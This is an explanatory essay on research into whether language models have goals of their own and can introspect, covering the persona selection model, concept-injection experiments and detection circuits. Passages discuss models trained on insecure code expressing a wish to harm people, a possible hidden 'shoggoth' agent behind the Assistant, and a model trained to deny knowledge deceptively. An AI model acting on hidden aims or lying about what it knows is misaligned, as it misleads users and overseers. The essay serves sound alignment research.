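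An assumption about which goals are likely or which errors are normal can restore an answer. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and think that people must share some of them because they often agree about what others want. A common one in machine learning is that people choose better actions more often and otherwise err at random. This assumption fails when errors are systematic, since a chess player who keeps falling for the same trap would seem to want to lose her queen. A more flexible method starts from random errors and then adjusts the planner to fit the systematic ones. Orseau and colleagues relied on similar assumptions when they limited their agents to four goals. Without such limits, the possible agents would include one that wants nothing, which is no different from a device.

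Evidence from inside the system can also help. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has to call or fold. She may want to take his money or to flatter him by letting him win. One program for Alice estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above half. Another estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below half. Both programs might call on the same hand, but their code shows what each Alice wants, as long as the variable labelled "chance of winning" represents that. The variables in a neural network have no labels, so researchers would have to test what they represent. If they patched in a higher estimate, the Alice who wants money should become more likely to call and the other more likely to fold.

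### The character and what may be behind it

AI assistants often behave as if they had goals, and researchers disagree about why. Marks, Lindsey and Olah, of Anthropic, propose that a model learns in pre-training to simulate many characters, both real and fictional, and that post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They call this the persona selection model. It implies that people who talk to Anthropic's assistant Claude are talking to something like a character in a story. Marks and colleagues are unsure whether the character's traits explain all of an assistant's behaviour, or whether the model also has aims of its own.

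The idea that training teaches a model what kind of character it is playing explains some results that a list of separate habits would not. Models trained to insert security flaws into code went on to express a desire to harm people in unrelated conversations. This fits the idea because malicious people are more likely to write such code. When the training prompts asked for insecure code, the broader change did not occur, although the code was essentially the same. Researchers also found a feature in OpenAI's GPT-4o that strongly controlled the change and was active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pre-training text.

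Marks and colleagues also argue that the simpler route for post-training is to adapt the machinery that pre-training has already produced for simulating characters with goals, rather than build a new agent. This argument is based on how training works, but it isn't conclusive. Networks have learned to play Go by reinforcement learning without any human examples, so training can produce goal-directed behaviour that doesn't come from a character. Marks and colleagues expect that much larger amounts of post-training would create more opportunities for such behaviour to develop.

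The possible additions differ in what they posit and in what would support them:

| Explanation | Observation that would favour it |
|---|---|
| The Assistant alone, simulated by a model without goals | The Assistant's traits predict behaviour in new situations, and the remaining errors serve no purpose |
| A simple mechanism that chooses between characters | Every reply fits some character, but the choices serve an aim that none of the characters has |
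| Another character who is playing the Assistant | The Assistant's behaviour changes when that character's interests are at stake |
| A story that the model is following | The Assistant changes when the plot calls for it, without having planned to |
| An agent unlike any character, nicknamed the shoggoth after a fictional monster | Different characters skilfully promote the same outcome, which none of their traits explains |

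Some evidence counts against a strong version of the shoggoth view. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat format, the model continued the request as if it were part of a computer file. Outside chats, models like this mostly behave like ordinary text predictors and show no sign of a consistent goal.

A coin-flip experiment is harder to interpret. The prompt was a message from a user who would assign Claude Sonnet 4.5 a harmless or a harmful task, depending on a coin flip. The text stopped just before the result, so the model was completing the user's words rather than the Assistant's. In one case, heads led to the harmless task, and the model gave "heads" a probability of 88% and "tails" 1%. The pattern recurred across 50 versions of the prompt, but the model before post-training usually gave both results about the same probability.

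The preference might belong to the underlying model, or the Assistant's traits might leak into other text. Dumas, on the forum LessWrong, suggests that the character may have some power over the simulator and steer the text towards what it prefers. Leakage looks ad hoc if the coin flips are the only evidence for it, but it can be tested. If researchers retrained the Assistant to prefer different harmless tasks, leakage implies that the coin flips would shift towards those tasks, whereas a separate agent with its own aims could keep favouring the old ones.

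Marks and colleagues attribute many unhuman errors to the model's limited ability to portray the Assistant character. That is plausible for miscounted letters, but the same explanation could excuse almost any behaviour. One reasonable limit is to reject it when the errors consistently advance a goal, since incompetence shouldn't do that. The forum post *LLMs roleplay characters* argues that most major developers other than Anthropic make almost no effort to give the Assistant a coherent character. If the Assistant has few stable traits, those traits can't predict much of its behaviour, and a failed prediction is weak evidence of something behind the character.

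A model can deceive without playing a deceptive character. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, or Bob, whose knowledge stops at 2020. Its developers train it to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn to play an Alice who lies, or it might switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up, in which case neither character lies. Asking about another event, from 2023, later in the same conversation could help distinguish the two, because the lying Alice should answer and Bob should not be able to.

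## Does a model that reports on its own states need a separate monitor?

When an AI assistant says it is "fairly sure" of an answer, it may be reporting something about its own state, or it may only be saying what the Assistant character would say. If such reports are sometimes accurate, one possible explanation is that the model has a monitor, a process that represents the model's own states rather than just using them. Another is that the processes that produce its other answers also produce these reports, in which case no separate monitor is needed.

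Philosophers disagree about whether people need a separate monitor, as *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) explains. In 2003 Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich proposed that people have a dedicated mechanism for monitoring their own minds. Peter Carruthers argues instead that people know their own minds through the same capacity they use to read other people's. On his view, a man who notices that he has checked the front door three times may infer that he is anxious, much as his wife would from watching him.

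Carruthers needs one fewer mechanism, but he has to explain all self-knowledge as interpretation, including knowledge of thoughts that a person has never acted on. His account fits findings that people often make up explanations of their own behaviour and can mistake a feeling of familiarity for knowledge of what they will remember. These errors don't refute Nichols and Stich, because a monitor might detect some mental states and miss others.

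A similar dispute concerns animals. Suppose a monkey must pick the denser of two patterns, but can skip a trial for a small, certain reward. It skips mostly when the patterns are nearly alike. Researchers took behaviour like this as evidence that animals monitor their own uncertainty. Carruthers offered first-order explanations, which appeal only to states about the world. The monkey might have learned to skip whenever two patterns look similar, without representing its own uncertainty. Morgan's canon would favour that explanation. According to Singh and colleagues, progress eventually required evidence from the brain as well as from behaviour.

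### Did you carry?

Suppose that the adding model can also answer questions about itself. After it adds 27 and 15, a researcher asks whether it carried a one, and it correctly says yes. It could have got this answer in several ways:

- **From the digits.** The model works out that 7 + 5 is more than 9. Anyone who saw the sum could do the same.
- **Through a direct link.** The carry signal raises the score of the word "yes", just as it raises the tens digit of the answer.
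- **Through a monitor.** A further part of the model represents the fact that the carry signal is on, and other parts can use this information, for example to decide which sums to check again.

Patching can rule out the possibility that the model bases its report on the digits. If the researcher copies the carry signal from 27 + 15 into the run on 21 + 15, a model that relies on the digits will still report no carry, while a model with a direct link or a monitor will report one. Reporting a carry would meet the first of Singh and colleagues' two conditions for introspection, privileged access, which means that the report depends on internal states in a way that the input alone does not reveal.

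Their other condition is second-order computation. The report has to come from a representation, such as "my carry signal is on", that is about another of the model's representations. Singh and colleagues compare this to reflection in programming. An ordinary program uses the values in its memory, while a reflective program can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on them.

Neither the patching experiment nor ablation by itself can distinguish a direct link from a monitor. Cutting the direct link would stop the model from reporting its carries but leave its sums intact, so the link is a real part of the network and separable from the adding. But the link doesn't represent anything about the carry signal.

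### Reports that the input explains

Some apparent successes don't even show privileged access. Ji-An and others measured a model's activations along some direction while it read short descriptions of people's actions, and labelled each description by whether the measurement was high or low. They then gave the model labelled examples and asked it to label new descriptions. The model did well, which suggested that it could read its own activations.

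Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the same labels, using only the numbers that represent the words before the model's layers process them. For labels derived from the main directions of variation in the activations, the classifiers did at least as well as the model. They also tried labels from a direction fitted to randomly assigned categories, so that the labels no longer matched anything in the descriptions' meaning. The model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always guessing the more common label. These findings leave the original result as only weak evidence that the model has access to its activations. The drop in accuracy doesn't prove that it lacks access, since an arbitrary direction might be hard to learn from a few examples even with access.

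They found the same problem in a study of conflicting beliefs. For example, a model has learned that the capital of France is Paris, but the prompt gives evidence for Rome. The model then has to predict which of three categories describes the strength of one of these beliefs. Llama 3 70B chose the right category 46% of the time for the belief it had learned in training. A classifier that received only the words "France" and "Rome", with no sign of a conflict, was right 50% of the time.

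Other evidence for privileged access is stronger. In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) asked models to predict their own behaviour without first reasoning in writing. In one task, models predicted a particular word of their reply, such as the fifth. In another, they predicted which side they would take in an ethical dilemma after thinking it through. On average, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021). But a model can do this by starting the computation that would produce its reply and reading the result, as Singh and colleagues point out about an earlier study with a similar design. This process uses information that outsiders don't have, but none of that information has to represent the model's own processing.

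### Injecting a thought

A test of self-report is easier to interpret if the researcher controls the state the model is asked to report. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, does this by concept injection. He computes a steering vector for "bread" by recording a model's activations on the request "Tell me about bread" and subtracting the average activations for the same request about other words. He then adds this vector to the activations in one layer while the model reads a question. In the prompt, he tells the model that a researcher can inject thoughts into its mind, and asks whether it detects one and what it is about.

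At the best injection layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed and correctly named the injected concept in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one. Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the model claimed to notice the injected thought before it mentioned the concept's word, because otherwise it might have inferred the injection from its own output.

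Asking for a yes or no also matters. If the question were "What are you thinking about?", the injection might push the model to say "bread", and "I am thinking about bread" would be accurate even if the model had recognised nothing. Reporting that it has detected a thought takes a further step, which Lindsey says must involve a metacognitive representation, such as a representation of "a thought about bread" rather than just an impulse to say the word. He acknowledges that his evidence for such representations is only indirect.

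He did rule out some simpler explanations. Injection might make a model say yes to everything, but it did not increase yes answers to unrelated questions whose correct answer was no. The model might also claim a detection only because doing so lets it mention the injected concept, such as bread. When the prompt allowed it to name any concept if it detected nothing, it still detected injections in 18% of 50 trials.

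In another experiment, Lindsey put an irrelevant word into the model's reply and asked afterwards whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually said the word was an accident. If he had injected the matching concept before the word appeared, the model more often said it had meant to say the word. The injection had the strongest effect a little over halfway through the layers, whereas the model detected injected thoughts best when they were injected about two thirds of the way through. Lindsey concludes that different introspective tasks use different mechanisms. Anyone who proposes a single monitor for all of the model's states would need to explain why the best layer changes with the task.

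### A circuit for detection

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Macar, Yang and colleagues, including Lindsey, looked for the mechanism in Gemma 3 27B. They injected 500 concepts and sorted them into 242 that the model detected fairly often and 258 that it mostly missed.

The simplest explanation would be that one direction in activation space makes the model say yes, and that some concepts happen to lie along it. To test this, each concept's vector was split into two parts: one along the direction that separates the averages of the two groups, and the remainder. Each part was then swapped separately with the corresponding part of a random concept from the other group.

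| Injected vector | Concepts usually detected | Concepts usually missed |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 66.1% | 8.8% |
| Part along the direction swapped | 39.0% | 34.2% |
| Remainder swapped | 44.4% | 32.8% |

Swapping the part along the direction and swapping the remainder worked about equally well. If the direction explained everything, the first swap would have exchanged the two detection rates and the second would have had no effect. In a further test, the researchers took pairs of concepts and injected "A minus B" and then its opposite, "B minus A". The model detected both for 23.3% of 1,000 pairs of usually detected concepts and for 3.2% of pairs of usually missed concepts. A single direction could make the model say yes to at most one injection in each pair.

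Macar and colleagues then traced detection to features in the model's blocks of neurons. They call some features in later layers gates, and these promote the answer "No". The most important gate is most active without an injection, and its activity falls as an injection gets stronger, whatever the injection's direction. Features in earlier layers, which they call evidence carriers, become more active with stronger injections and suppress the gates. There are hundreds of thousands of carriers, each sensitive to its own direction.

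A small example shows how carriers that respond in one direction can control a gate that responds to both. Let x be the strength of an injection along some line, which can be positive or negative:

first carrier = x if x is positive, otherwise 0

second carrier = −x if x is negative, otherwise 0

gate = 10 − first carrier − second carrier

The gate is at 10 with no injection. An injection of 6 or −6 lowers it to 4. If the model outputs "no" when the gate is above 5 and "yes" otherwise, it will detect both injections.

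Interventions support this account. When the researchers injected a concept but held the top gates at their normal values, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they injected nothing but gave the gates the values from an injected run, the model claimed to detect a thought in up to 25.1% of trials. Ablating all the carriers for the main gate roughly doubled its activity during an injection. Features that promoted the answer "Yes" had no such effects, so the model seems to detect an injection when the gates promote "No" less strongly.

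Naming the concept relies on largely different mechanisms. The model still named it 46.2% of the time, compared with 57.7% before, when the gates were held at their normal values and the reply was prefilled with a claim to have detected a thought. Detection worked best for injections in the middle layers, while naming kept improving as injections moved towards the last layers.

### What training adds

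Before post-training, Gemma reported detecting an injection in 42.3% of trials without one and about as often in trials with one, so its reports did not distinguish the two. Macar and colleagues traced how this changed during training in OLMo 3.1 32B, whose developers have published versions from each stage. The model's reports did not distinguish the trials after it had learned to imitate good answers, but they did after direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the better one more probable and the worse one less probable.

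The effect seems to depend on the contrast between the better and worse answers in each pair. In new training runs on 5,000 pairs, preference training raised detections 14.4 percentage points above false alarms. Imitating only the better answers left detections 13.5 points below false alarms, and shuffling which answer counted as better left the two about equal. The training data did not need to cover any particular subject.

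The abstract calls the circuit "absent" in models that have had only pre-training, but the earlier Gemma had a much weaker version of the main gate's pattern. Training may have strengthened a weak mechanism instead of building a new one.

Post-training also seems to hide some of the ability. Macar and colleagues suspected that models learn to deny having thoughts the same way they learn to refuse requests, so they ablated the refusal direction. At a fairly low injection strength, detections rose from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. The gates' pattern did not change, so they are not just part of the refusal mechanism.

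A greater willingness to say yes could explain this large rise, even if the model became no better at sensing injections. Suppose that the evidence for an injection varies from trial to trial along a bell curve, that an injection moves the curve up without changing its shape, and that the model says yes when the evidence exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold would then produce the new figures if the original false alarm rate was about 0.1%, which is hard to distinguish from zero without thousands of control trials. This explanation agrees with the researchers' view that the model already had the ability and that refusal suppressed it.

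### Detecting without identifying

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) injected 821 concepts into two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Qwen's answers reported up to 53.9% of the injections, depending on the layer, but named the right concept in at most 13.9%. When they named a wrong concept, it was "apple" 74.8% of the time. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong answer. The wrong answers were unrelated to the injected concepts and tended to be common, concrete and pleasant things.

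Detection and identification also responded differently when Lederman and Mahowald changed the experiment. When they made the model say the injected word before the question, correct identifications rose by up to 17.7 percentage points in Qwen, and detections by up to 11.4. When they stopped the injection once the model began its reply, detections hardly changed, but the model mentioned the right concept much less often if the injection was in the later layers. Correct names also came later in the reply than wrong ones. The model seems to first detect that something is odd and then guess the word, with the continuing injection gradually shifting the guess towards the right one.

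The circuit in Gemma would help explain this. Many carriers are specific to a subject, such as geology for "granite", but they all act on the same gates. In the small example, an injection of either 6 or −6 could put a gate at 4. A gate that adds up thousands of carriers loses even more information about which were active.

This combination doesn't fit neatly with either theory of human self-knowledge. When the model guesses the content, it does something like the interpretation Carruthers describes, but it doesn't seem to detect the oddity by interpreting its own words. Lederman and Mahowald compare the combination to an influential account by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, who argued that people often invent explanations for what goes on in their minds.

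Some of the detections are doubtful, however. At many layers, Qwen under injection was just as likely to say that another model had received an injected thought. (Lederman and Mahowald interpreted this control differently in an earlier version of their paper.) Even at one of the better layers, injection made Qwen claim 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and in 16.3% of its coherent replies it affirmed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Qwen claimed to detect its own injected thoughts more often than this at that layer, so a readiness to say yes to strange questions doesn't fully explain the detections. But that readiness does make plain factual questions too weak a control.

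### The threshold rule

Suppose the total size of a model's activations normally stays below 100, and an injection always raises it above 110. A feature that switches on at 105 and makes the model write "my activations were altered" would give perfectly accurate reports, but anything else that pushed the size above 105 would produce the same sentence. Singh and colleagues use a rule like this to show that accuracy and privileged access don't establish second-order computation. They compare such a feature to a bimetallic strip, which bends as the temperature changes. Saying the strip represents the temperature adds little unless some system uses it to stand for the temperature.

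Lindsey's experiment has only two kinds of trial, so "someone altered my activations" and "something is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials. Singh and colleagues therefore added trials in which they injected nothing but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept and related everything to it. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B, which had both shown Lindsey's pattern, often classified these trials as injections. When the researchers also offered "the text was manipulated" as an answer, Llama did little better than chance and mostly chose injection, while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Gemma 3 27B, the model with the gates, failed this test as well.

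These failures are good evidence that the reports don't track injections specifically, but weaker evidence against a monitor. A person can notice that she is anxious without knowing whether the cause is bad news or too much coffee, and a model might represent the state it is in without representing how it got there. If the only choices are "injected thought" and "nothing unusual", the first is also a fair description of an obsession that someone has just planted. Singh and colleagues accept that a monitor could be unable to identify causes. They add that a model could pass their test without a monitor, by learning what each kind of manipulation looks like.

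The circuit that Macar and colleagues found is more elaborate than a threshold on size, and they ruled out the size of the injected vectors as an explanation for which concepts the model detects. But their main tests were aimed at a single direction, and a model could pass them without a monitor. The small example with two carriers would detect both "A minus B" and "B minus A", although it only subtracts two numbers from ten and compares the result with five. Thousands of carriers make the detector sensitive to more kinds of disturbance, but their combined effect could still work like a threshold.

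So the circuit can be real, causally important and largely separate from the machinery that names concepts, and still be more like the direct link in the adding model than like a monitor. Neither group claims more than this. Macar and colleagues describe the reports as grounded in the model's internal states, and say that simulated introspection is difficult to distinguish from genuine introspection. Singh and colleagues cite that work as a first step towards the evidence needed to show that a model has a monitor.

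### Reports that emerge during training

Accurate reports can also appear without any training in reporting. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, trained Qwen3-32B to make choices for 100 characters, each with random preferences about five attributes. One character, Gregor Samsa, had to choose between washing machines that differed in attributes such as noise and price. The training examples showed only which option each character should choose. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the model how heavily it had weighted each attribute.

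Early in training, the model's choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the intended preferences, but its reports had a correlation of only 0.25 with its own choices. Later in training, the first correlation was 0.92 and the second was 0.83. Atkinson and colleagues found that the information about preferences had meanwhile moved five or six layers earlier. They suggest that this let the model's existing machinery for putting things into words use it. A result from a smaller model supports this: it reported badly when training could change all 40 of its layers, but much better when training could change only the first 10, 15 or 20.

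They also estimated how much each part of the newly trained weights contributed to choosing and to reporting. Across 32 pairs of models, the two patterns of contributions had an average similarity of 0.34 in models that reported accurately and 0.08 in models that didn't. The parts that mattered most for one task also reproduced much more of the other in the accurate models than in the inaccurate ones. The two groups' similarity scores overlap, so we can't conclude from a low score that a particular model's reports are unreliable.

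Here the better reporters showed more overlap between choosing and reporting, as one would expect if both drew on a single store of preferences. The result doesn't require a monitor. It may not even require self-knowledge in the usual sense, because the prompt told the model to imagine being the character. The model could have answered by recalling what Gregor Samsa likes, just as it would describe anyone else's tastes. That would be close to Carruthers's theory, although the experiment doesn't show how the model treats its own preferences.

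### An experiment that could decide

Singh and colleagues list three kinds of evidence that would support the existence of a monitor. Its signal should generalise across the relevant cases, other processes should use that signal as information about the model, and researchers should be able to distinguish what the signal represents from the cue that triggers it. Researchers could test all three on the gates in Gemma.

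They would first have to say what the gates are supposed to represent, because "the model's own state" is too vague to test. A reasonable proposal is that low gate activity means "a concept is active that nothing in the text accounts for". Researchers could then separate this content from the two most obvious cues, the strength of the disturbance and the oddness of the prompt, and predict how the gates should behave:

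| Trial | If the gates only detect a disturbance | If the gates represent an unexplained concept |
|---|---|---|
| Inject "bread" into a conversation about tax | Gates fall | Gates fall |
| Inject nothing, but say that the model is obsessed with bread | Gates fall if the prompt is odd enough | Gates stay high |
| Inject "bread" into a recipe for toast, at the same strength | Gates fall | Gates stay high |
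| Inject "bread" into the tax conversation, but reduce other activity so that the total disturbance looks normal | Gates stay high | Gates fall |

Researchers should repeat the same four trials with many concepts, and with oddities that involve no injected concept, such as a word someone has put into the model's reply.

Even a perfect result would not rule out a sophisticated direct link, so the experiment also has to test how the model uses the signal. Macar and colleagues have set the gates to their values from injected runs during runs without an injection, and measured how often the model claimed to detect a thought. Researchers could repeat this while the model does something else, such as answering a factual question or solving a sum. If the gates are part of a monitor, the model should become more cautious, for example by checking its work or expressing less confidence, even though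 nobody has asked about injected thoughts. If they are only a link to the word "no", its behaviour on these tasks should stay the same.

Finally, holding the gates at their normal values should impair the model's judgements about its own states but not its judgements about other people's states or about odd passages of text. Damage elsewhere should be able to do the reverse, which would complete a double dissociation. The comparison with judgements about other people's states matters most for Carruthers, who would expect the same damage to impair those judgements and the model's judgements about itself.

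If the gates passed all these tests, a first-order account would need a separate link for each kind of disturbance and each use of the signal, so one monitor would soon be the shorter explanation. If the gates responded to any sufficiently odd prompt and affected only the answer to Lindsey's question, a detector of unusual activity would be enough. The results could well be mixed. For instance, the gates might pass the tests with injected concepts but play no part when the model disowns a word that someone else put into its reply. That would support a narrow monitor for one kind of state, and the model's other reports would still need their own explanation.
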